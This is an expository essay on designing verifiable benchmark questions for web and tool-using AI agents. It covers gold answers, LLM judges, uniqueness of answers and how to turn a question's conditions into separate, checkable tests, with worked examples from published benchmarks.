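# Building Verifiable Benchmarks for Web and Tool-Using Agents from Checkable Conditions

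## Web agents, benchmark questions and how answers are checked

Benchmarks for web and tool-using agents are collections of questions or tasks with stored answers. Researchers use them to measure how well an AI system can look things up, combine what it finds and act through software. These systems are language models with access to tools such as a search engine, a page reader, a map service or a database of company accounts. Many of the questions ask for one thing that meets several requirements, called conditions, such as a company with its headquarters in a certain town, a loss in a certain quarter and a share price that swings less than the market. A program can usually mark the answer by comparing a name or number with the stored one. Whether the resulting score is meaningful depends on how the builder chose and checked the conditions.

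### What an agent does in a run

An agent here is a language model plus a program that carries out the model's requests. The model reads the question and writes a request, such as a search query. The program runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes an answer or runs out of steps.

A tool is any function that the program will run when the model requests it. In *InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 77 tools, each tool comes with a machine-readable description of its name and inputs. The model replies with a structured call. The program turns the call into a snippet of Python, runs it in an isolated environment and appends the output or error message to the conversation. The agent may make at most 20 calls. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gives its agents a web search that returns up to ten results, a page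 reader and a Python interpreter, and allows up to 250 steps per question.

Such settings affect the score. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the surrounding program together. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this can matter. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% of the questions correctly when it could see only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each search result, and 43.6% when it also had a tool that opened whole documents.

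### What an item holds and how a judge marks it

An item is one question or task plus everything the builder stores for grading it. At minimum, it has a question and a gold answer, the answer that counts as correct. Items in BrowseComp, a widely used set of 1,266 hard fact-finding questions that OpenAI released in 2025, have only these two parts.

The 621 items of InfoMosaic-Bench include sub-answers as well as a final answer. One item asks for the ticker symbol of a European technology company headquartered in Espoo, Finland, with a net loss in the first quarter of 2025 and a beta below 1 (beta measures how strongly a share moves with the market). The gold answer is NOK, the symbol of Nokia. The item also gives a sub-answer for each condition: Espoo, Finland; a net income of minus 59 million euros; and a beta of 0.626. These values can be used to test the conditions separately, but they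 are not needed to mark the final answer.

A piece of code, a person or another language model can judge whether an answer passes. Code is fast and consistent, but Anthropic warns that it is brittle. A strict string comparison, for example, would reject "Nokia (NOK)" if the answer key has "NOK". People are slow and expensive, so builders of search benchmarks often use a language model. In InfoMosaic-Bench, the judge is prompted to extract the final answer from the agent's reply without computing anything itself. In another prompt, it receives the question, the gold answer and the reply, and must choose one of four verdicts, with a small margin of error allowed for numbers: correct, approximately correct, incorrect, or no answer present.

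This seems to work well on short answers. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, checked 200 of their judge's verdicts by hand and disagreed with one. Answers with several names need a further rule. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, pass such an answer only if it contains every member of the stored set and nothing else. If they had accepted incomplete but otherwise correct sets, one open model, Gemma 4 31B, would have scored 15.5 percentage points higher.

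This kind of judge only checks whether the agent's short answer and the gold answer name the same thing. It doesn't open any web pages to verify the gold answer, so if the gold answer is wrong, even a flawless judge will fail every agent that gets the question right.

### The live web and a fixed corpus

A benchmark's builder can have agents work on the live web, where they use a commercial search service and read pages as they are that day. The builder can instead give every agent the same search tool over a fixed corpus, a collection of documents that does not change.

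The main reason to freeze the document collection is fair comparison. Search services change without notice and do not disclose how they rank pages, so an agent's score can change even when the agent doesn't. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions using BM25, a classic keyword method, and 70.1% using a modern neural search tool over the same 100,195 documents. On the live web, nobody could tell how much of such a gap came from the model. Freezing also saves money and time, especially in training. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues moved an agent's training from live search to a local collection, which cut the time spent waiting for search results from 186 seconds per run to 0.8. An agent searching the live web might also find a published copy of the answers, and this risk grows as a benchmark becomes better known. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) points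 out that BrowseComp's questions and answers now appear in papers, leaderboards and logs.

A frozen corpus can only support questions whose evidence it contains. Chen, Ma and colleagues could gather and verify documents for 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. Their corpus is also small, and they built it around the questions, from supporting pages and deliberately chosen distractors. To test whether this distorts results, they enlarged it to about 9.8 million documents. The better search tool still came out ahead, though they tested only two rather weak agents. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues took questions from four existing datasets and used a much larger corpus of 553 million documents that others had collected for training language models. No frozen corpus can test whether an agent finds last week's news, so LiveBrowseComp uses the live web. Each question depends on a fact from the 90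 days before its construction.

### Hard to find, easy to check

In either setting, the builder wants questions that are hard for the agent to answer and easy for the judge to check. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Answering a BrowseComp question may require visiting hundreds of websites, but anyone with a candidate answer can search directly for whether it meets the conditions. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark in the same style, requires its question writers to choose questions whose answers are hard to find by direct search but easy to verify once found.

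An answer can be harder to find than to check. Suppose an archipelago has 200 lighthouses, and a question asks for the one that dates from before 1860, stands over 30 metres tall, burned down once and had a keeper who later sat in parliament. No page sorts lighthouses by their keepers' later careers, so an agent may have to read about dozens of them. Checking whether a given lighthouse fits takes only four lookups, one for each condition.

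A gold answer reduces the judge's work further. Wei describes this as doing some of the research in advance. The builder does the four lookups once, and after that the judge only has to compare names. Wei also notes that this only partly works for "Name a Dutch soccer player", where a list of famous players helps but may well omit a correct answer.

The lighthouse question escapes this trouble only if Varnholm is the sole lighthouse that fits, and the four lookups do not show that. They concern Varnholm and say nothing about the other 199. Written out, with conditions *C*₁ to *Cₙ* and a candidate *a*, the two claims are:

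- *a* fits: *C*₁(*a*) and *C*₂(*a*) and … and *Cₙ*(*a*) are all true.
- only *a* fits: for every other candidate *b*, at least one of *C*₁(*b*), …, *Cₙ*(*b*) is false.

Checking the first claim takes *n* lookups, here four. Checking the second takes at least one successful exclusion for every other candidate, here 199. If the staff records of a dozen old, tall, once-burned lighthouses have disappeared, no number of lookups can establish the second claim. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that it is typically easier to prove that a mathematical problem has a solution than that it has none, because it is hard to know whether one has looked hard enough. Proving uniqueness is the harder kind of task because it means proving that no second solution exists.

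A builder with a complete list of lighthouses can at least work through it, but most questions about the web come with no such list. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, who had agents search for rival answers to their questions, call the outcome a best-effort judgment because a guarantee would require checking all 553 million documents. They don't count a failed search as evidence for or against a rival answer, and they do not accept a question if it has a rival answer they can neither confirm nor exclude.

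Zhao and colleagues examined 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and found errors in ten, including some questions with more than one fully supported answer. One such question was about which team an esports player previously belonged to. The gold answer was Jin Air Green Wings, but the player had also spent part of 2016 on Ever8 Winners, and an agent that gave that answer would have been marked wrong.

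Results from November 2026 suggest that even a strong agent can't be relied on to confirm that a question has no rival answers. Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, asked agents to find every qualifying answer in a large collection. The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached an F1 score of 64.4%. F1 falls both when an agent misses answers and when it adds wrong ones. Agents built on OpenAI's Codex rarely acknowledged that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the collection.

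### What a single mark hides

Even with a sound gold answer, a single right-or-wrong mark per item doesn't show how many conditions an answer meets or whether the agent checked them. Suppose a question asks for a lighthouse that is old and tall, once burned, and had a keeper who entered parliament. An agent that names a lighthouse meeting all but the last condition gets the same failing mark as one that names an airport. Another agent answers "Varnholm" without searching, because it is the most famous lighthouse in the islands, and gets the same passing mark as an agent that checked all four conditions.

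Wrong answers often meet many of a question's conditions. Zhao and colleagues broke questions into separate checks and applied them to five wrong answers from each of two models. The answers from GPT-5-mini met 26 of 60 checks (43.3%), and those from Gemini 3 Flash met 67 of 83 (80.7%). The sample is tiny and the models did the checking themselves, but human reviewers overturned only five of those 93 positive verdicts. The same pattern appears at full scale in InfoMosaic-Bench, where GPT-5 with web search gave the right final answer to 38.2% of the items and passed 67.5% of the tests on individual conditions. Two other models gave the right final answer about equally often (25.4% for Grok-4 and 24.2% for o4-mini), but Grok-4 passed 39.4% of the condition tests and o4-mini passed 61.7%. Some of that difference may come from how much each model writes in its reply, since the judge can only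 credit sub-answers it finds there.

Agents also often get right answers without doing the work, though how often depends on the model and the questions. Luck plays a small part in this, and memory a larger one. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which tests agents on document collections, estimates that chance alone would get about 3% of its questions right, through yes-or-no and two-way choices. To test memory, LiveBrowseComp gave six recent models four tries at each BrowseComp question without any tools, and the best, MiniMax M2.5, got 44.5% right at least once. On BrowseComp-Plus, by contrast, *DeepStress* (2026) reports that the models it tested almost always scored close to zero without search. Different models and the four-tries rule probably explain part of the disagreement.

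Newer models can answer more of these questions without search. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, some of which they had revised. With one try and no tools, it answered 52.5% correctly, against 85.0% with search. On HotpotQA, an older set of questions based on Wikipedia, search added only five points to 89.7%. We can't tell from these results whether the model had memorised the questions or inferred the answers from broad knowledge, but either way it gets credit for a search it didn't do.

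An agent can also search without finding documents for every step that the answer depends on. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered 90.1% of the questions that CMASS took from DeepSearchQA, a benchmark whose answers are often sets of items, but the documents it retrieved covered an average of 75.7% of the steps behind the answer. A judge needs the record of the run as well as the final answer to detect such gaps.

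### Three aims for a question

Builders of these benchmarks pursue three aims that are hard to achieve together. *Verifiability* means a judge can tell from recorded evidence whether an answer meets each condition. *Uniqueness* means exactly one answer meets all the conditions. *Realism* means the question resembles something a person would ask an agent to do.

The answer to the lighthouse question is easy to verify and could be shown to be unique after 199 exclusions, but the question is unrealistic because hardly anyone who wants to know about a lighthouse would describe it by its keeper's later career. In its guide, Anthropic suggests that developers begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which makes realism easy to achieve. Anthropic also concedes that experts may disagree about whether an answer to an open research request is comprehensive, and for such requests a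 builder has no single gold answer to store.

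## What a condition is and what makes it checkable

A question with several conditions has the form "find *x* such that *C*₁(*x*) and *C*₂(*x*) and … and *Cₙ*(*x*)", where *x* is the unknown and each condition is a statement about *x* that is either true or false. Some questions ask for an attribute of *x* instead of *x* itself. In the Nokia item, *x* is the company and the attribute is its ticker symbol.

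Each condition picks out a set of things, and the answer is whatever belongs to all of the sets. *WebShaper* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a method for generating questions to train search agents, uses this set notation to plan a question before writing it. The notation allows "or", so "played in 2004 or 2005" is one condition with two permitted values. Conditions can also exclude things, as in some queries from *QUEST* (2023), a collection of search queries based on Wikipedia categories. The systems tested on *QUEST* often returned wrong results because they ignored a "not".

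### Why store a value

Most conditions require some quantity or property *q* of *x* to lie in a permitted set *P*. For "beta below 1", *q* is beta and *P* is the set of all numbers below 1. The sub-answer is the value of *q* for the gold answer, here 0.626, and anyone who sees it can tell that the condition is true.

Storing the value is more useful than storing "true" because an auditor can look up Nokia's beta again and compare it with 0.626. The value also shows how much room there is for error. Nokia's beta would have to rise by more than half before the condition failed, but if the stored value were 0.98, a small rise would be enough. And an agent can match "true" just by repeating from the question that Nokia "has a beta below 1", while an agent that replies with 0.63 probably looked it up.

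Du and colleagues leave the value empty for some conditions that they regard as direct factual checks. One item describes a YouTube video uploaded in September 2025, about 2 minutes and 36 seconds long, from a channel with over 1.7 million subscribers. Its top comment has over 1,000 likes and mentions "Earthquake" and "Baby scene". All four sub-answers are empty, although the builder could easily have stored the date, length, subscriber count and comment text. Without these values, a judge has nothing to compare the agent's findings with, and nobody can later check whether the channel had 1.71 million or 17 million subscribers when the builder looked.

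### Hops, sub-questions, rubric lines and subgoals

Papers on these benchmarks also count hops, sub-questions, rubric lines and subgoals, and they often use these terms loosely. A builder who confuses them will write tests for the wrong things.

A hop is a step in finding or supporting the answer. *Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022), a survey, calls the definition ambiguous, and later papers have not settled it. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) counts one hop for each document used, however many facts the model takes from it. *Zero-Shot Multi-Hop Question Answering via Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Large Language Models* (2024) treats hops and sub-questions as the same thing.

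Conditions are easier to count because they are in the wording of the question. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues divide the question's text into non-overlapping spans and link each span to the hops that establish it. Several hops may establish one condition, and one hop may support several. One of their BrowseComp questions has six conditions and a request for a name, but the proposed reasoning has only three hops. The question concerns a magazine that ran an article about its editor's great-aunt and, about 24 years later, another article that quoted a passenger's letter. The proposed evidence showed that the teacher Hannah Breece was the writer Jane Jacobs's great-aunt, but not that Jacobs edited a magazine that ran an article about Breece. The audit found that three of the six conditions had only partial support, which a check of the final answer, Edward Winslow, would not have revealed.

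A sub-question asks for a value, while a condition specifies which values are acceptable. For example, "What is Nokia's beta?" is a sub-question and "beta below 1" is a condition. The value 0.626 answers the sub-question and satisfies the condition. An agent can answer the whole question correctly without knowing such values. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (2020) found that the best systems of the time failed many sub-questions of questions they had answered correctly.

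A rubric line is a requirement on the agent's reply. *MARCA* (2026), a set of 52 questions about groups of things, includes a question that requests a report on the film winners at the 82nd Golden Globes. Its checklist lists the names and details that a complete report must contain. Some requirements on a reply do come from conditions, and *LongSearchEval* (2026), a method for grading long web searches, distinguishes the two. The number of results the user wants affects the coverage score, while the constraints on each result determine whether it is acceptable. Only these constraints are conditions in the sense used here.

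The number of checks can also differ from the number of conditions. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark in which users change their goals midway, counts free breakfast as one condition when a user wants hotels that offer it. If the agent returns five hotels, the benchmark checks each one separately.

A subgoal is something the agent must do or bring about, such as creating a calendar entry. It differs from a condition like "Nokia's beta is below 1", which is true whether or not any agent runs. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), which tests assistants on phones, specifies in advance for each task whether its judge should check the agent's tool calls, the final state of the phone or the agent's behaviour towards the user.

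### Parallel conditions, chains and nested questions

A question's conditions can be parallel or form a chain. *K-BrowseComp* has 300 questions written by people, of which 140 have parallel conditions and 160 are chains ("parallel-branching" and "multi-hop" in the benchmark's terms). Each question has at least four conditions or steps.

One of the parallel questions asks for a song that is the fourth track on a 2025 album, has a title of five Korean characters and contains the word for "it's okay" seven times. An agent with a candidate song can check these conditions in any order. One of the chains starts from question 29 in the Korean-language section of a mock university entrance exam held in June 2018. The agent must find the poem that question discusses, identify the poet's tenth collection, and give the title of its thirteenth poem. It can't look for the collection until it knows the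 poet.

In *SearchAtlas*, a tool that turns search records into graphs, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a chain as a set of conditions in which at least one refers to something the question doesn't name. The agent must identify that thing before it can check the condition. In a good search, the evidence for each parallel condition should lead fairly directly to the answer, while most of the evidence for a chain should lie along one path. They combined measures of how the evidence was arranged with measures of whether the conditions had played a part in reaching the answer and how much the agent had relied on memory. The combined score distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, at 0.84 to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

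Structure also affects how to read failed tests. An agent that picks the wrong song may still get its track number and title length right, so each test adds some information. But an agent that picks the wrong poet will report the wrong collection and the wrong poem even if it does everything else correctly, so three failed tests may reflect one mistake.

Many questions combine the two structures. Xia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Open Data Synthesis for Deep Research*, which presents a method called InfoSeek for generating training questions, call these hierarchical constraint satisfaction problems. They define the answer to a question *x* (here the letter stands for the whole question) as

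*H*(*x*) = *S*(*c*₁) ∩ … ∩ *S*(*cₖ*) ∩ *H*(*y*₁) ∩ … ∩ *H*(*yₘ*)

where *S*(*c*) is the set of things that meet condition *c*, the sign ∩ means "what the sets have in common", and each *H*(*y*) is the answer to a sub-question, which may have conditions and sub-questions of its own.

They illustrate all three structures with Alan Turing:

- **Parallel:** Which mathematician was born in London, studied at Cambridge and earned a PhD at Princeton in 1938?
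- **Chain:** Which country's capital was the birthplace of the scientist who solved the Enigma code? (The gold answer is England, though "the United Kingdom" seems at least as good.)
- **Nested:** This is the parallel question again, but in place of "London" it has "a European city whose official language is English and whose population exceeds five million".

The formula doesn't quite work as written. In the nested question, the sub-question's answer is London, and a set of mathematicians has nothing in common with a set of cities. The formula needs a further step from London to the people born there. Tao and colleagues include this step and also show how to turn a nested question into a flat list by giving each unnamed thing its own letter. With *x* now for the mathematician and *y* for the city, the nested Turing question becomes:

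- *x* is a mathematician.
- *x* studied at Cambridge.
- *x* earned a PhD at Princeton in 1938.
- *x* was born in *y*.
- *y* is a European city whose official language is English.
- *y* has more than five million inhabitants.

The task is to find an *x* for which some *y* makes all six lines true. This form suits a benchmark builder because every line is a condition that can have its own sub-answer. The sub-answer is London for "*x* was born in *y*" and a population figure for the last line.

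### A worked example: the Austin company

One finance question in InfoMosaic-Bench asks for the stock symbol of a technology company that meets four numbered conditions. The gold answer is CORZ, for Core Scientific, which runs data centres and mines bitcoin.

| Condition | Stored sub-answer |
|---|---|
| Headquarters in Austin, Texas | Austin, Texas |
| Net profit in the first quarter of 2025, net loss in the second | $580,693,000; −$936,799,000 |
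| Share price up 10% to 20% for the year as of 19 September 2025; beta above 5.0 | 15.68%; 6.6067 |
| Revenue of $70 million to $80 million in the second quarter of 2025 | $78,628,000 |

All the values fall within the permitted ranges, and anyone can check Core Scientific's accounts. Core Scientific (2025) reported second-quarter revenue of $78.6 million in an announcement from Austin. Core Scientific (2026) repeated that figure and reported a net loss of $936.8 million for the same quarter.

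The conditions also need their dates because the company's results change from year to year. According to the later announcement, it lost $347.2 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $1,155.3 million in the second, when its revenue was $164.2 million. If the question had said only "a profit in the first quarter and a loss in the second", a reader in late 2026 would have concluded that CORZ was the wrong answer.

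Two of the item's four conditions are compound, which makes their tests harder to interpret. The date in the third condition clearly applies to the share price, but it's unclear whether it also applies to beta. "Publicly traded technology company" is also a condition, but it has no test or sub-answer, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a bitcoin miner is a technology company.

### What a checkable condition needs

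To decide whether *q*(*x*) lies in *P*, a judge must also know the time *t* and the source *s* to use for the value of *q*. If the wording leaves *q*, *x*, *P*, *t* or *s* open, two careful people can disagree without either making a mistake. A checkable condition therefore needs a named quantity, a threshold, a date and a source.

A checkable condition specifies a quantity. "Reported a net loss" specifies profit, while "did badly in early 2025" could refer to profit, revenue or the share price. The quantity doesn't have to be a number. It can be the city where a company has its headquarters, for example.

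A checkable condition needs a threshold or a list of permitted values, and formal notation doesn't guarantee that a builder gets these right. Tao and colleagues explain their method with a question about footballers "born in 90s" who played in the 2004–05 season for an East German team founded in 1966. Their formula for the question gives the team's founding year as 1996 and accepts any birth year from 1900 to 1999. The difference in birth years matters because anyone born in the 1990s was at most 15 years old during that season.

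A condition needs a date if the value it checks can change. K-BrowseComp requires a reference date in any question about time-sensitive facts. When a user's request contains a relative date such as "next weekend", DynaRev gives its judge the date the agent ran. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues require evidence for the period the question specifies, so a revenue figure for the wrong quarter doesn't count.

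**A checkable condition needs a source if sources can differ.** Reliable sources will give the same headquarters for Nokia, but a stock's beta depends on the market index and period that the data provider uses. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long research tasks, records whether a value has independent sources that agree, sources that disagree, or only one source. It also grades the sources, and 61% of those it records are primary, such as a company's own filings. A builder can record this information without naming the source in the question. If the question uses "according to" to attribute a claim to a source, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues require evidence that the claim comes from that source.

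A person who doesn't know the gold answer should also be able to reach the verdict. This requirement tests whether the builder has met the others. Someone who knows that the answer is CORZ will tend to read "technology company" in whatever way includes CORZ. For the same reason, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues mark ambiguous wording for repair instead of interpreting it in favour of the stored answer.

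Reviewers for *DSABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with several databases, first see the request and descriptions of the databases, but not the gold answer or the query that produces it. They judge whether the request is complete, which databases it needs and whether only one set of databases fits. The organisers save these judgments before showing the reviewers the rest. Builders of web questions could similarly show reviewers each condition with the facts about five candidates, without saying which one is the gold answer, and ask which candidates pass. If the reviewers disagree, the condition needs rewording.

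### Three vague conditions

Another InfoMosaic-Bench item combines finance with biology. Its gold answer is EDIT, the ticker symbol of the gene-editing company Editas Medicine. Several of the item's conditions would fail such a review.

The company must have its headquarters in a US city "renowned for its high density of universities". The stored value is Cambridge, Massachusetts. That gives the company's location but doesn't show that the condition is true, because there is no measure of density, no threshold and no source for the renown. A reviewer who didn't know the gold answer could also accept a company in Boston, which is across the river and has more universities.

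The vagueness may be deliberate, since Du and colleagues reword conditions that make the answer too easy to find. But a condition can be checkable without revealing much about the answer. "A US city with fewer than 150,000 people at the 2020 census and at least two universities founded before 1900" doesn't name Cambridge, and anyone can check it.

The company's "early-year quarterly report" must also show "minimal revenue" and a loss per share slightly under one dollar. The stored values are revenue of about $4.658 million and a loss of $0.92 per share, both for the first quarter of 2025. The condition names clear quantities but gives no threshold for revenue and no year. A young drug company with no revenue seems to fit "minimal" better than one with $4.7 million. The builder could have written "revenue below $5 million and a loss of $0.90 to $1.00 per share in the quarter ending 31 March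 2025".

The share-price condition is vague, though this is harder to notice because the stored value is so exact. The price must have more than doubled "over a mid-2025 season", and the sub-answer gives a rise from $1.13 on 1 April to $2.51 on 31 July, or about 122%. Those dates span four months, which is longer than any season, and nobody could have worked them out from the question. A reviewer who took "season" to mean June to August would have calculated a different figure.

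The item's remaining condition, by contrast, is that the company's treatments work by directly editing DNA. This condition contains no number or date, but it is easy to check against the company's description of its work.

A judge can still compare a reply with EDIT, but the vagueness affects the tests on individual conditions. It also makes rival answers hard to exclude, because nobody can show that a company in Boston with $6 million in revenue fails.

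### A test that is not a condition

In a third item from InfoMosaic-Bench, the tests are at fault. The question describes an ocean voyage by two ships. The smaller ship's commander had "a rank-style title", but another man had practical authority over navigation. The sailing was delayed because this man went inland to collect debts, and much later a regional museum hosted a lecture about him. The question asks who he was, and the gold answer is Richard Orchard.

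The item has three tests:

| Text of the test | Stored value |
|---|---|
| "In a transoceanic venture undertaken by two vessels" | Ark and Dove |
| "the smaller craft had a commander with a rank-style title" | Captain Wintour |
| "Historic St. Mary's City (HSMC)" | Richard Orchard |

An agent has to identify the ships and the commander along the way, so those two values are reasonable sub-answers. But "Historic St. Mary's City" is not a condition, and it doesn't appear in the question. It is presumably the museum that hosted the lecture, which would make it the sub-answer to a condition the builder left out. The value stored beside it is the final answer.

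The item therefore checks the final answer twice and leaves the most informative conditions untested. An agent that names Captain Wintour, Richard Orchard and the two ships passes all three tests, even if it found nothing about the navigation, the debts or the lecture.

*HopRefusalBench* (2026), which tests whether agents decline unanswerable questions, has a rule that would catch this kind of mistake. It counts a hop only if the question's wording requires it, so a hop that appears only in the builder's hidden reasoning doesn't count. The equivalent rule for conditions is that every test must match a phrase in the question and every requirement in the question must have a test.

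Under that rule, the builder would keep the tests for the ships and the commander, and attach "Historic St. Mary's City" to the phrase about the museum lecture. The claims about navigation and debts would each need their own test, with a sub-answer from a historical source. Richard Orchard's name would appear only once, as the gold answer.

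## When one condition should become several tests

A checkable condition may contain two or three requirements, so the builder has to decide whether a judge should give one verdict on it or several. Du and colleagues give a rule for this in their paper's appendix. When they can turn a condition into a sub-question with a sub-answer, they store the sub-answer, which is 0.626 for "beta below 1". When a condition has no explicit sub-answer, for example because it is a direct factual check, they split it into several independent tests.

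The rule is puzzling because a direct factual check often has nothing left to split. Du and colleagues' published examples don't clear this up. By this rule, the four empty values in the YouTube item should mean that none of its conditions has a sub-answer, yet the video's length, 2:36, is an obvious one. Perhaps the four tests came from splitting a longer description of the video. Even then, the splitting is incomplete, because the last test still checks several things about a comment. The question about the Austin company has the opposite problem, because one of its conditions has two stored figures, a price change and a beta, but remains a single test.

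I think the rule uses one feature of a condition to decide about another.

 Whether a condition has a value to store and whether it contains several requirements are separate matters, and all four combinations occur in the benchmark:

| | Value stored | No value stored |
|---|---|---|
| **One requirement** | Beta below 1 (0.626) | Uploaded in September 2025 |
| **Several requirements** | Price up 10% to 20% and beta above 5.0 (15.68%; 6.6067) | A top comment with over 1,000 likes mentions two phrases |

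The rule splits the conditions in the right-hand column, but the ones that may need splitting are in the bottom row.

Both problems affect the judge. Du and colleagues' prompt for condition tests instructs the judge to compare each sub-answer in the reply with the stored one and to return "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt has no instruction for an empty stored value, so a judge that reads "2:36" in a reply could pass the reply because that value agrees with the condition, or fail it because the value doesn't match "null". The prompt also doesn't cover a reply that gets the price change right but leaves out beta.

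### Three meanings of "independent"

The tests produced by splitting a condition are supposed to be independent, but independence can mean at least three things, and splitting can ensure only one of them.

Two conditions are logically independent if neither implies the other. A builder could split "headquartered in Espoo, Finland" into "in Espoo" and "in Finland", but every company that passes the first test also passes the second, so the second adds nothing. After splitting a condition, the builder has to check that the parts are independent by looking for a possible candidate that meets the first and fails the second, and then for one that does the reverse. Checking pairs isn't always enough. If a company has revenue of $80 million, costs of $100 million and a loss of $20 million, no single figure implies another, but any two determine the third.

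Two tests are independent in their evidence if a judge can decide each one without first deciding the other. For example, the Austin company's price change comes from a price history, and its beta comes from a data provider's calculation. Both figures may well appear on the same web page, which is fine as long as the judge can still decide each test separately. Splitting a condition can give tests this kind of independence if the builder words each test so that it makes sense by itself.

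Two tests are statistically independent if passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the other. This is almost never true of conditions on the same unknown thing. Suppose an agent finds the right company in 40% of its runs and then reports both figures correctly. In the other 60% it has the wrong company, and each figure independently has a one in ten chance of being close enough to the stored value to pass. The agent then passes each test in 46% of runs (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1). If the tests were independent, it would pass both in about 21% of runs (0.46 × 0.46). Instead it passes both in 40.6%, and once it has passed one test, its chance of passing the other is 88%. Rewording the tests can't remove this dependence, because both results depend on finding the company. Ten such tests therefore give much less information than ten separate questions, which affects the error bars on a score.

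Du and colleagues also use "independently" in a different sense. While refining a question, they have an agent with web search try to solve each condition alone, to see whether it gives the answer away. If it does, they may reword it, add to it or combine it with another, so a compound condition can be a deliberate way to make the question harder. That is a reason to keep the combined wording in the question, but each part can still have its own test.

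### What splitting gains

The main argument for splitting a condition is that a narrow test shows where an agent went wrong. For this reason, *VeriWeb* (VeriGUI Team, 2025), a benchmark of 302 long research tasks, divides each task into an average of 4.3 subtasks and stores a fixed answer for each.

In the Austin item, an agent that fails the combined test on price and beta may have used the wrong end date, taken beta from a different provider or never looked for beta. Two tests would at least separate the first mistake from the other two. They would also make maintenance easier, since the share price on 19 September 2025 is a historical fact but data providers keep recalculating beta. A maintainer could repair or withdraw the beta test and leave the price test alone.

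More tests aren't always better, though. *VeriWeb* uses the number of subtasks as a rough measure of difficulty. A program discards tasks with too few subtasks, and a language model then reviews the rest, with instructions to send back most tasks with fewer than four for revision. A human or model writing the tasks can meet such a minimum by splitting one fact into two subtasks.

Subtasks can also drift from the question. One of the published examples asks for the earliest known warship that sank on its maiden voyage, along with its location, the museum that displays it and an anchor-related artifact. The answer is the *Vasa*, a Swedish ship that sank in 1628. But the first subtask asks for a list of shipwrecks found mainly with multibeam sonar, which the task never mentions, and the second picks the one that sank earliest. None of the six subtasks tests whether the ship was a warship or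 was on its maiden voyage, so an agent could pass all six without checking either condition. Matching every test to a phrase in the question, and every requirement to a test, would have exposed both problems.

### When two requirements share an unnamed thing

The main objection to splitting is that when a condition describes something without naming it, different things can pass the separate tests. Suppose the lighthouse question required a keeper who was born in Iceland and later sat in parliament. A builder might split this into "had a keeper born in Iceland" and "had a keeper who later sat in parliament". A lighthouse would pass both tests if its keeper in 1880 was born in Iceland and its keeper in 1910 later sat in parliament, even if no single keeper met the original condition.

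In general, the original condition has the form "some *m* is *P* and *Q*", where *m* is the unnamed thing. Splitting it into "some *m* is *P*" and "some *m* is *Q*" drops the requirement that the same *m* satisfy both. Every candidate that meets the original condition still passes the two tests, but others may pass too. A builder who uses these weaker tests may accept a wrong gold answer or, when searching for rival answers, find some that don't meet the original condition.

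Whether splitting is dangerous depends on what the requirements share. Splitting is safe if they share the answer itself, because a test of Nokia's headquarters and a test of Nokia's beta are both about Nokia. It is also safe if there can be only one *m*. A company normally has one chief executive on a given day, so "its chief executive on 1 January 2025 was Finnish" and "its chief executive on 1 January 2025 was an engineer" concern the same person. Without the date, they might concern two different people.

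Even a single *m* can let a wrong answer pass if the builder identifies it only by name. While checking BrowseComp, Chen and colleagues found a question that asks for a book whose author later returned to acting. The gold answer led them to a book whose listed author shared a name with someone who had returned to acting, but the writer and the actor were different people. A test that the named person wrote the book and a test that the named person returned to acting would both pass on good evidence, even though the gold answer is wrong.

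Checking each clue alone can't reveal this kind of mistake. Chen and colleagues had their annotators first mark the words in a document that supported each clue, then decide whether all the clues and evidence together would let a person answer the entire question. The second task can reveal the mistake.

The magazine question that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues audited has a similar gap, spread over more steps. Their record links each part of the question to one of three hops:

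| Part of the question | Hop | Verdict | What the evidence lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A magazine ran a twentieth-century article about someone | 1 | Partial | Any magazine article; the source was a book |
| who served in an area separated by the Bering Strait | 1 | Covered | |
| and was the editor's great-aunt | 1 | Partial | Any sign that Jane Jacobs edited the magazine |
| 24 to 25 years later, the magazine ran another article | 2 | Partial | The magazine's name, the article's date and the interval |
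| about the country's native inhabitants | 2 | Covered | |
| which drew on a passenger's letter | 3 | Covered | |
| Who wrote the letter? | 3 | Covered | |

All three partial verdicts involve the magazine, which the question never names. The covered parts mostly concern one person or one document: Hannah Breece taught in Alaska, an article discusses the Wampanoag people, and Edward Winslow wrote a letter. Looser tests could have passed even the third part, because Breece was the great-aunt of someone who prepared her memoir, and a judge who didn't check what that person edited might have accepted that.

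The sixth part is marked "covered", but the auditor noted that Winslow's letter appears in the right article only if the fourth part holds, and the fourth part lacks support. Counting covered parts therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Keeping the link

One remedy is to start from the question's wording, as Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues do by linking non-overlapping spans of it to hops. This keeps a requirement from being counted twice, and a span with no hop reveals a gap. The auditor treats the proposed hops as provisional and adds any that are missing. The audit prompt includes examples of reasoning that people had rejected, in some cases because it lacked a fact needed to connect two steps.

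This mapping helps only if words such as "the editor" and "another article" get the same attention as names and dates. Recording when one verdict depends on another would also help. The sixth part of the magazine question would then be marked "covered if the fourth part holds".

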